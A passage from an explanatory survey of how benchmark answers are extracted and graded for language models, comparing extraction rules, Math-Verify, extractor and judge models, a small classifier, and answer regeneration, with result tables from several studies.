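| GSM8K | strict-match | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GSM8K | flexible-extract | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K | instructed-format | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
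| GSM8K | answer-is-correct | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |

The largest difference for a single model is on GSM8K, where Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under strict-match and 93.5% under instructed-format. But instructed-format changes the prompt, so the model wrote new responses, which could account for part of the difference. The three rules that share the original prompt give a fairer comparison, and the model's scores under them still range from 3.3% to 89.6%.

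On GSM8K, the choice of rule also changes which family of models appears better at arithmetic. The two DeepSeek models scored 69.2% and 85.1% under flexible-extract, while no Qwen3 model reached 34%. But all three Qwen3 models beat both DeepSeek models under answer-is-correct.

No rule was best for every model. Instructed-format gave Qwen3-32B its highest GSM8K score, but R1-Llama-8B scored 14 points lower with it than with flexible-extract. R1-Llama-8B may have ignored the instruction, or the instruction may have made its answers worse, and the scores alone don't show which.

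On MMLU-Pro, the harness's own rule did best for all five models, probably because the harness's developers wrote it for that benchmark. The flexible-extract pattern that Jo and colleagues print accepts only the letters A to D. If they used it unchanged on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, it could not have returned E to J, which may be why all three Qwen3 models scored about 47% with it.

Using another evaluator's extraction rules doesn't always reproduce their score. The publicly reported MMLU-Pro score for Qwen3-32B was 79.8%, but Jo and colleagues got 63.0% when they used the publisher's extraction rules. They suggest that more specific prompts raised the published score. Their limit of 4,096 tokens per response may also have lowered their score. They recommend having the model state its answer again instead of refining the rules.

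### How often each step of a cascade is used

The original MMLU-Pro program uses a cascade to find the answer (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026, *ABCD*). It first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both fail, it takes the last standalone letter from A to J. If there is none, it picks an option at random, which earns a point about one time in ten on a ten-option question.

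The third step can mistake the word "I" for an answer on ten-option questions, where I is the label of the ninth option. For example, a response that ends with "I hope this helps" can count as choosing that option. Four-option tests don't have this problem.

Nowak and colleagues adapted this cascade for a study of whether models exploit the options' labels and positions. They replaced the option letters with dashes and told models to finish with "the answer is" and the full text of their choice. The first two steps take the text after the last "answer is" or the last "Answer:". The third looks for the last word-for-word mention of an option, and the fourth takes the last sentence of the response. A small model that measures similarity in meaning then selects the option closest to the extracted text.

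They counted how often each step supplied the answer on MMLU-Pro, across every order of the options they tested:

| Model | "answer is" (%) | "Answer:" (%) | Option text (%) | Last sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 95.62 | 0.01 | 2.59 | 1.78 |
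| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 95.99 | 0.70 | 2.08 | 1.23 |
| Ministral-3-8B-Base | 97.34 | 0.04 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.57 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.69 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4 | 99.12 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

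The first step was enough in more than 95% of responses for ten of the 13 models. The two DeepSeek models were the main exceptions. Nowak and colleagues read some of those responses and found mostly formatting faults, such as missing spaces, rather than missing answers. They describe the last-sentence step as rarely used. This is true on average, but the step supplied the answer in 17% of responses from one DeepSeek model, so a comparison between that model and Gemma-3-12B would depend partly on how well the step works.

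These percentages show how often each step found some text, but that text isn't always the model's answer. The last-sentence step almost always returns something, and the similarity model must then choose an option even if the sentence doesn't contain one. As a result, the evaluator may misread a response instead of failing to extract an answer. Nowak and colleagues expect the last sentence to be more informative than a random guess, but they don't report how often it leads to the option the model meant.

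The first step probably succeeded so often largely because the prompt told models to use the phrase and showed them worked examples. On the same benchmark, Jo and colleagues' strict-match marked Qwen3-14B correct on only 13.0% of the questions, while Nowak and colleagues' phrase rule found text in 98.57% of that model's responses. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the prompt, because only the first figure is an accuracy and the two patterns differ. Still, a simple rule can work well when the prompt tells the model which phrase to use.

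The third step, which searches for the option's text instead of its letter, would find the right option in the running example because the reply contains only one of the four numbers, 51. But if the reply had ended "The others, 53, 59 and 61, are prime", this step would wrongly take 61, just as the rule for the last letter returns D.

### Mathematical answers and the Open LLM Leaderboard

Mathematical answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters, because a program has to find the expression, convert it into a form it can calculate with and decide whether it equals the reference answer. The grader for the mathematics test on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, made errors at all three stages. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, 2025) describes these errors and the effect of replacing the grader.

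The test contained 1,324 difficult problems from school and university mathematics. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the model had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old grader took the answer from that sentence and passed it to SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. The new grader, Math-Verify, handles more answer formats and more kinds of mathematical object.

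| Stage | Text or comparison | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's" followed by 1/9 | nothing | 1/9 |
| Extraction | 5 in a box, followed by "cars" | nothing | 5 |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | nothing | the two intervals |
| Parsing | 100% | nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
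| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

Most of the extraction and parsing errors left the old grader with no answer. The error with the equation of the plane was worse because the grader recorded 0, an answer the model never gave, even though the model had used the required sentence.

Hugging Face used Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, an increase of 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose by 8.27 points and prealgebra scores by 6.93, and some models gained almost 90 points on those topics. Hugging Face attributes these increases to answers in the form of sets and matrices, which Math-Verify handles better.

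The average gain was under five points, but the old grader's errors were much larger for some model families. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in boxes, which the old grader couldn't read. Hugging Face first noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below the results their developers had reported.

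The old grader's extraction rule was partly justified because all five examples in the prompt ended with the required sentence, so a model that ended differently had failed to follow a demonstrated format. Hugging Face objected that the test was supposed to measure mathematical ability, and a model can solve a problem without copying a sentence. The examples also don't justify the parsing errors, which affected models that did copy the sentence.

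Higher scores don't by themselves prove that the new grader is more accurate, since a lenient grader can also raise scores by accepting wrong answers. Treating 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 is reasonable for many problems but questionable when the problem requires an exact value. One row of Hugging Face's table lists 4 as Math-Verify's result for a box containing 41. This is probably a typo, though a real misreading would look the same. The examples strongly suggest that the old grader rejected many correct answers, but Hugging Face doesn't report how often people agreed with the new grader's decisions.

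The change reordered the top 20 in mathematics. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and almost all the models directly below them were derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tasks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down rose by 200 places or more.

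## Using a model to read the answer

None of the extraction rules returned option A for the running example, because the reply never uses A as a label. A language model given both the question and the reply can work out that the boxed 51 is option A and that the reply mentions (B), (C) and (D) only to rule them out. Evaluators therefore often have a second model read the response.

### Extractors, judges and classifiers

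An extractor model finds the answer in another model's response, and a separate program compares that answer with the reference. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of extractors trained for this task. An xFinder model receives the question, the response, the expected type of answer and the list of possible answers, but not the reference answer. It returns one item from the list or "[No valid answer]". For the running example, it should return A.

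With a suitable prompt, a general-purpose model can also act as an extractor. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the very difficult academic test Humanity's Last Exam, gives the model only the response and asks it to return the contents of the box or, if there is no box, the final conclusion. In the running example, the model would return 51 because it has no options to compare the number with. If a response gives several answers, the model returns them all, separated by commas, so the matching step has to handle a list.

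A judge model does extraction and matching in one step. It receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and returns a verdict. Evaluators don't have to write rules for treating 18 and $18 as the same answer. But a verdict alone doesn't show which answer the judge took from the response, so someone who checks the score later can't tell whether an error came from extraction or matching. Judges of harmfulness have no reference answer and raise different problems.

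Most judges return "correct" or "incorrect". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained judges that can also return "invalid", for responses that break off, repeat themselves endlessly or refuse to answer.

A small trained classifier can do the same job as a judge with much less computation. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, built one with 210 million parameters. It receives the same three texts as a judge and outputs the probability that the response is correct, rather than a written verdict. A response counts as correct if that probability is above 0.5. The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor.

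### How accurately xFinder reads

Yu and colleagues trained xFinder on 26,900 responses. GPT-4 labelled each response twice, using different prompts, and people relabelled all responses to mathematics questions and any response whose two labels differed. The test below used 4,482 human-labelled responses to 11 question sets that were not in the training data. Extraction accuracy is the share of responses from which a method took the same answer as the human readers, and judgment accuracy is the share that it correctly marked right or wrong.

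| Method | Extraction accuracy (%) | Judgment accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval's rules | 39.8 | 70.0 |
| EleutherAI harness's rules | 67.8 | 85.9 |
| OpenCompass's rules | 74.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4 | 69.6 | 84.2 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4 | 97.5 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2 | 97.6 |

Judgment accuracy is higher than extraction accuracy in every row because many misreadings don't affect the score. If the correct answer is A and the model chose B, a method that records D still marks the response wrong. An accuracy score can therefore be roughly right even when many of the recorded answers are wrong, which matters to anyone studying which wrong options a model chooses most often.

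The comparison puts the rules at a disadvantage because the prompts for these responses didn't ask for a particular closing phrase. On a separate test set whose prompts did ask for one, the EleutherAI harness's rules extracted 81.1% of answers correctly. GPT-4 is also an old model. Its row shows its results as an extractor in the first column and as a judge in the second. Letting it reason before judging raised its judgment accuracy to 88.4%.

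The small extractor is cheap. Processing 800 responses cost about $5 with GPT-4 and 2 cents with the smallest xFinder model.

### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues independently tested xFinder on responses from eight small models. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked for errors. The models received the questions in four prompt settings: alone, with an instruction to answer exactly as "Answer: [label]", after five solved examples, and with an instruction to reason first. Human annotators read 1,000 of the responses, 250 from each setting, without knowing the reference answer or which model had written the response.

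The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two readers will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the two readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers agree on 90% of responses and would agree on 25% by chance, kappa is 0.65 / 0.75, or about 0.87. Molfese and colleagues multiply the result by 100.

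| Method compared with human readers | Question alone | Format instruction | Solved examples | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 74.7 | 94.1 | 90.4 | – |
| Extraction rules | 90.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen (0.5 billion) | 94.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 90.3 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion) | 95.8 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 89.7 |
| Another human reader | 98.2 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97.0 |

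When the prompt fixed the format or showed examples, 18 simple patterns agreed with people almost as well as an extractor with 8 billion parameters. The extractors helped most when the models reasoned first, but they were still about seven points below the human readers.

The rules fell from 97.9 to 84.3 when the model reasoned. Molfese and colleagues attribute this fall to letting models write freely, but the prompt for the reasoning setting also told models to give their answer exactly as "Answer: [label]". That instruction alone did not keep the answers readable, partly because the 512-token limit cut off 10 of the 250 responses in that setting before the intended answer was clear. Larger models with a higher token limit might do better.

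If the four letters are about equally common, chance agreement is near 25%. A kappa of 84.3 then means the rules differed from people on about 12% of responses, and 89.7 means xFinder-Llama differed on about 8%, or 19 of the 250. The two xFinder models' scores in that setting differ by about one response, which is too small a gap to show which model is better.

The method used to extract answers can change what a study concludes about reasoning. With rule-based extraction, Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 57.4% with the format instruction and 53.0% when it reasoned first. With xFinder, it was 58.1% and 58.0%. Reasoning appeared to lower the accuracy of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B by 5.4 points each with rule-based extraction, but to raise it slightly with xFinder.

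### Responses that contradict themselves

Molfese and colleagues examined the cases where xFinder and the annotators disagreed. Usually, xFinder had assigned an option to a response that the annotators had marked as having no valid answer. This happened with 29 responses in the reasoning setting and five in the setting with only a format instruction. The most common fault was that the response gave two conflicting answers, as in the one that argued for Europe but concluded "Answer: B. Africa".

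To measure this weakness, the researchers built a dataset called MMLU-Adversarial, with 1,000 examples of inconsistent reasoning and 1,000 of multiple answers. They created the inconsistent examples by having the model Gemini 1.5 Flash change only the final answer of real responses. One altered response says that the correct amount of toothpaste is "A. A smear" and then explains that dentists recommend a pea-sized amount, which is option B. For the multiple-answer examples, Gemini wrote convincing explanations for more than one option. People then checked the examples by hand.

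Under the annotators' guidelines, an extractor should return "[No valid answer]" for every response that is inconsistent or gives multiple answers. xFinder-Llama did so for 1.9% of the inconsistent responses and 10.9% of those with multiple answers. For xFinder-Qwen, the rates were 0.6% and 0.9%.

These rates partly result from two different definitions of the answer. Yu and colleagues defined the answer in a reasoned response as the one stated after the reasoning, so an extractor that returns B for "Answer: B. Africa" is doing what they trained it to do. The annotators looked for a claim that the rest of the response supported. Yu and colleagues' definition doesn't justify the extractor's answer in the toothpaste case or for a response that argues for two options in turn. Under their definition, a response also has no valid answer if it contains two candidate answers and no reasoning before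 the final one.

The problem is smaller in ordinary use than the adversarial dataset might suggest. The annotators found conflicting answers in 23 of the 1,000 real responses, and in 11 of the 250 in the reasoning setting. If an evaluator counts invalid responses as wrong, assigning options to those 11 could raise a model's accuracy by at most 4.4 points. It can't lower accuracy, so the error always favours models that contradict themselves.

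Judges have similar trouble with invalid responses, which are neither right nor wrong. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising these than correct or incorrect responses, and often overlooked repetition and truncation. An evaluator can detect both without a model, by checking for repeated text and whether the response reached its token limit.

### Readers that answer the question themselves

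An extractor needs the question and the options to match an answer of 51 to option A. But it can also use them to solve the question and return its own answer. If the response is ambiguous, the evaluator may then credit the tested model with the extractor's answer.

Molfese and colleagues tested for this with three made-up responses that contain no answer. Responses A and B list all the options and say, in slightly different words, that one of them is correct and easy to identify. Response C says "The correct option is:" and then lists every option. The adversarial rate is the percentage of questions for which xFinder returned an option anyway. Relative accuracy is the percentage of those returned options that were correct. These are the results on MMLU-Redux:

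| Made-up response | xFinder-Llama: adversarial rate | xFinder-Llama: relative accuracy | xFinder-Qwen: adversarial rate | xFinder-Qwen: relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.9 | 68.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| B | 54.0 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 28.0 |
| C | 15.3 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 23.1 |

The larger extractor was clearly answering the questions. The options it returned were right about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its relative accuracy reached 89.9% on two easier tests. Molfese and colleagues say the smaller extractor was also answering the questions, because its adversarial rate was as high as 96.9%, but its relative accuracy on these questions was close to chance. It returned an option when it shouldn't have, perhaps by favouring a position in the list, but there is little sign that it was answering the questions.

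An extractor that picks an arbitrary option adds about one undeserved point for every four ambiguous responses. An extractor that can solve the questions adds a point for most ambiguous responses, and adds more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. A more capable extractor could therefore inflate scores more, unless its training also makes it better at leaving the answer blank.

A judge model's own knowledge can also interfere with its marking, even though it has the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and had 13 judge models mark answers that matched either the true or the false reference. A judge following its instructions should accept an answer that matches the reference it was given. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.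 Half the answers matched the false reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 50%.

Newer judges that reason did much better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Qwen3-30B fell from 99.0% to 85.2% with thinking and from 98.6% to 49.3% without it. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models were not reliably more resistant. That is true within the model families they compared, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of their datasets.

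The problem also seems limited to false references that clearly conflict with the judge's knowledge. Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered differently from the true reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's own answer. The judge's marking was about equally accurate with either one. A judge can therefore often mark questions that it would get wrong itself, provided the reference is correct. The risk is greater when a benchmark's references are mistaken, out of date or deliberately counterfactual, because the judge may mark by its own knowledge instead, without any sign of it.

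One precaution is to hide the question from the model. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained their classifier on only the response and the reference answer, its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice tests and stayed at 93.9% on mathematics. It fell by five percentage points on questions about a passage of text, where the question often determines whether two phrasings mean the same thing.

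### Rules, judges and a classifier on the same responses

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods, using responses from 36 open models to 15 sets of questions. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models to finish every response with "Final answer:" and the answer, and an extraction rule took whatever followed those words. The rule-based grader then required an exact match on multiple-choice questions, measured the overlap in wording on questions about a passage, and used Math-Verify for mathematics.

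They split the resulting loss of accuracy between responses in which the rule found no answer and responses in which it found text that the comparison then misjudged. The table shows some of the largest effects and one model that was hardly affected. All changes are relative to the study's reference labels.

| Model | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | No answer found | Wrong comparison | Average change in rank |
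|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | multiple choice | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | passage of text | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 | down 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |

Gemma-3 4B rose six places on multiple-choice tests, though its score barely changed, because the rules lowered the scores of the models ranked near it. Larger models lost points too. Llama-3 70B lost far more on mathematics than the 8B version, which lost 5.4 points. On one set of competition problems, the rule found no answer in 92% of the 70B model's responses.

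The large "wrong comparison" losses on multiple-choice tests probably have the same cause as the errors of Jo and colleagues' strict-match rule. Both rules keep any text that follows the letter, which makes the exact comparison fail. A rule that kept only the letter would probably recover many of the lost points, so the figures show how badly this rule can fail but are a poor guide to how well the best rules can do.

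The next table shows how often each method's verdicts agreed with the reference labels. The judges' figures are averages over the tests in each group.

| Method | Multiple choice (%) | Passage of text (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule and comparison | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| JudgeLM-33B, an older model trained as a judge | 66.5 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 55.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
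| Gemma-3 12B as judge | 97.4 | 88.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 98.0 | 84.5 | 94.9 |
| Trained classifier, 210 million parameters | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

A weak judge model can be much worse than a rule. General models of 12 to 14 billion parameters were far better than the rule, and using larger models or having them reason before the verdict helped little beyond that. The classifier did about as well with a small fraction of the computation. It also worked on responses from models not represented in its training data, usually losing less than one point.

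The reference labels in this study came from another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which read each question, response and reference answer. Eleven people checked a sample, making 3,212 judgments, and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. About a fifth of the disagreements were reading errors by the people, so the model's error rate is probably below 2.5%. A human audit in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* found a similar agreement rate, 98.7%, but mostly covered items already scored as wrong or unreadable.

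Nemotron's labels are accurate enough to show that the rule did badly, but not to rank the best methods. On one set of easy science questions, the classifier agreed with the labels 99.7% of the time, while people agreed with them only 96.9% of the time. Unlike the other judges, the classifier had also been trained on about a million labels from Nemotron, so it may have learned Nemotron's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them.

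Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate a method's accuracy against human labels as (2ρ − 1)A + 1 − ρ, where A is the method's agreement with Nemotron and ρ is Nemotron's agreement with people. For the classifier on multiple-choice tests, 97.7% agreement with Nemotron gives an estimated accuracy of 95.3%. The formula assumes that a method agrees with Nemotron equally often whether Nemotron is right or wrong. An independent judge should disagree with Nemotron more often when Nemotron is wrong, so the judge's true accuracy is probably higher than the estimate.

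Judges also make many more errors when the cases are chosen to be difficult. Liu and colleagues started with over 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three smaller judges agreed. On a test set drawn mainly from the remaining cases, GPT-4.1 was right 81.1% of the time and their largest CompassVerifier model 90.8%. Some errors came from applying the wrong standard, such as accepting an equivalent expression when the question asked for a simplified one. CompassVerifier was trained on data from the same collection, but it also led on a separate benchmark, with 89.7% against 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

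Some developers now use judge models for their own reports. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European model, used one after comparing rules and judge models against 1,200 human annotations.

### Calling a judge only when a rule fails

A judge model costs more to run than a rule, so some evaluators use one only when a rule finds no answer. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, first look for a box or the word "Answer:". If they find neither, they give a small OpenAI model the problem, the reference answer and the last 20 tokens of the response, and it decides whether the reference answer appears in those tokens in some form.

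This arrangement handles extraction failures but not misreadings, because a rule that returns the wrong text never triggers the judge. In the running example, the rule would find 51 in the box, so the response would not go to the judge even if the program then failed to match 51 to option A.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how much such a fallback helps by calling their classifier only when the rule found no answer. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.5% on multiple-choice tests, from 73.0% to 75.2% on passages and from 87.3% to 89.9% on mathematics. Using the classifier on every response gave 97.7%, 89.2% and 93.9%. The fallback achieved only 14% to 39% of that improvement, but it needed about a fifth of the computation when the rule found no answer in 20% of a model's responses. It would help more if the rule returned nothing in doubtful cases.

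Evaluators also disagree about how much of the response a judge should see. *xVerify* (2025), a judge from several of xFinder's developers, reads the whole response, including the reasoning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows its judge only the last 20 lines, so that earlier reasoning doesn't confuse the judge. This limit also removes most of the answers that the model tried and dropped.

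The 20-token limit in Prucs and colleagues' method is much tighter, and it doesn't suit the cases that reach the judge. They give long conversational endings as one reason the rule fails, but such an ending can easily fill 20 tokens, leaving out the answer. The closing remark in the running example would take up most of that limit. Checking whether the reference answer is present is also a weaker test than checking whether the model chose it, since a response might end by mentioning the correct number only to reject it.

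## Asking the model to state its answer again

Using an extractor or judge adds a second model, with its own knowledge and biases, to the evaluation. An evaluator can instead ask the model that wrote the response to state its answer again in an easy-to-read form. Jo and colleagues call this answer regeneration.

### How regeneration works

The model first responds as usual. The evaluator's program then adds "Answer:" after the original prompt and the whole response, and has the model continue the text with thinking mode off. On a multiple-choice test, the program records the option letter with the highest probability of coming next. On other questions, the model writes a short answer, and a simple rule removes any leftover formatting.

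In the running example, the prompt would contain the four options, the model's reply with 51 in a box, and "Answer:". The letter A should then be the most probable continuation, even though it never appears as a label in the reply.

Unlike the older option-probability method, regeneration compares the probabilities of the option letters after the model has reasoned. But it still always returns an option, even when the response contains no answer.

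Researchers used a second prompt to get a final answer before today's reasoning models existed. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding "Let's think step by step" made models reason without worked examples. With no examples to copy, the models had no fixed way to end, so the researchers gave the model the question, its reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and let it continue. They still needed a rule for extracting the answer from what the model wrote. For example, from "probably 375 and 376", their program took the first number, 375.

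The wording of the second prompt sometimes affected accuracy. When Kojima and colleagues replaced their task-specific phrases with a plain "The answer is", accuracy after reasoning changed by less than three points on 8 of 11 tests, but fell from 67.5% to 61.8% on questions about dates. Jo and colleagues report that small changes to "Answer:" made little difference with newer models.

### Results against rules and judges

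Jo and colleagues tested regeneration on the same five models they used to test their extraction rules. The table compares regeneration with the highest-scoring rule for each model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, they tried only one rule, answer-is-correct.

| Test | Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
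| MMLU | best rule | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| MMLU | regeneration | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | best rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | regeneration | 77.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 | 43.6 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K | best rule | 93.5 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 69.2 | 85.8 |
| GSM8K | regeneration | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |
| TriviaQA | answer-is-correct | 42.7 | 47.5 | 44.2 | 11.7 | 35.6 |
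| TriviaQA | regeneration | 55.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.1 | 55.8 |

Regeneration scored higher in every comparison except Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. On MMLU, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 5.0 points. An evaluator wouldn't know in advance which rule suits which model, so the gain over a rule chosen beforehand would usually be larger.

The researchers also checked whether regeneration returned the answer that the model had reached. They hand-labelled the answers in 300 MMLU responses on which the rule and regeneration disagreed. Regeneration matched these labels far more often than the rules did, but the reported results leave out responses with no definite answer or with several. In those responses, regeneration is most likely to produce an answer that the model had not already reached.

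A similar check on GSM8K was less encouraging. Where the two methods disagreed, regeneration was right in 16.3% of cases and the rule in 6.1%, so both were wrong in most of these cases.

On TriviaQA, Jo and colleagues compared regeneration followed by string matching with several judge models. Some judges were too unreliable to use. Qwen3-32B accepted only 3.1% of its own responses as correct, while R1-Llama-8B accepted 93.9% of the same responses. In hand-checked samples of 100, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted, and R1-Llama-8B accepted 64 answers that people rejected. String matching after regeneration never accepted an answer that people rejected.

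Jo and colleagues conclude that judges are biased and that string matching is more reliable. But they hand-checked only the judges with extreme results, not Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and R1-Qwen3-8B, whose scores were within two points of one another for every model tested. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge was usually accurate, so the extreme results may come from the particular prompt and models that Jo and colleagues used.

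### Reading the old answer or giving a new one

The main objection to regeneration is that the question is still in the model's context, so the model may answer it again instead of restating its earlier answer. A higher score doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 responses, a wrong answer in 15 and no answer in five. An evaluator that read every response correctly would give the model 80%. A method that also had the model answer the last five questions, and got four right answers, would give it 84% but describe the original responses less accurately.

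Unfinished responses are the clearest example, because if the model hasn't reached an answer, there is nothing to extract. Jo and colleagues nevertheless count it as an advantage that regeneration does better on these responses, even when the thinking contains no final answer. In the running example, suppose the thinking had stopped after "At first sight the answer is (B)". A regenerated A would show that the model can find the right option, even though it never chose A in the response.

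Unfinished responses could explain much of the improvement on MMLU. For Qwen3-14B, 2.9% of responses were unfinished, and the best rule marked 33.8% of those correct. If regeneration raised that to 75.7%, the model's MMLU score without reasoning, the overall score would rise by 1.2 points, which is the entire gain. The same calculation gives 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B, whose actual gain was 1.2, and 2.8 points for R1-Qwen3-8B, whose actual gain was 3.1. It accounts for less than half of the gain for R1-Llama-8B and about a quarter for Qwen3-32B. These are probably overestimates, because questions that a model fails to finish are likely to be harder than average.

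Jo and colleagues also had other models regenerate the answers, which helps separate the ability to read a response from the ability to answer the question. Each column below covers one model's MMLU responses, and each row gives the accuracy when a different model stated the answers.

| Model that states the answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
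| the same model | 87.1 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.3 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.5 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 67.8 | 79.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 86.9 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 80.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 84.2 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 70.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |

The smallest models must mostly be reading the responses rather than answering the questions themselves, because Qwen3-0.6B gets 86.3% from Qwen3-32B's responses, while even Qwen3-8B scores only 72.2% on MMLU without reasoning. The small models also keep most of the gain over the best rule for Qwen3-32B, so regeneration does recover answers that the rules missed. For Qwen3-8B's responses, however, the small models score within half a point of the best rule's 82.1%, so the gain there may have come from answering questions.

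The opposite happens with R1-Llama-8B's responses, where the score rises from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3-8B states the answers. Qwen3-8B is about the same size but scores much higher on MMLU, and it probably corrected some answers or supplied missing ones. It may also be better at finding the answer in a response, but that skill made little difference on the Qwen3 models' responses, where the one-billion-parameter models did almost as well as the large ones.

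A stronger model isn't always better at regenerating answers. R1-Qwen3-8B lowers all three Qwen3 models' scores when it regenerates their answers, and does worse at this than Qwen3-0.6B. It may do badly when made to answer without thinking. Its score of 80.7% when regenerating its own answers may therefore be too low, since Qwen3-32B gets 82.6% from the same responses.

Jo and colleagues advise evaluators to use the tested model for both steps. This ensures that any added knowledge is the model's own. The result fairly measures what the model can answer after writing its reasoning, but the restated answer may differ from the one it originally gave.

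In a more direct test, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning that Travels*) gave four weaker models the thinking traces of three stronger ones, adding a tenth of the trace at a time. At each point, the weaker model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. With the complete trace, the weaker models scored on average within 0.2 points of the stronger ones on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and within 0.5 points on MMLU-Pro. One of the weaker models solved only 15.6% of the AIME problems on its own.

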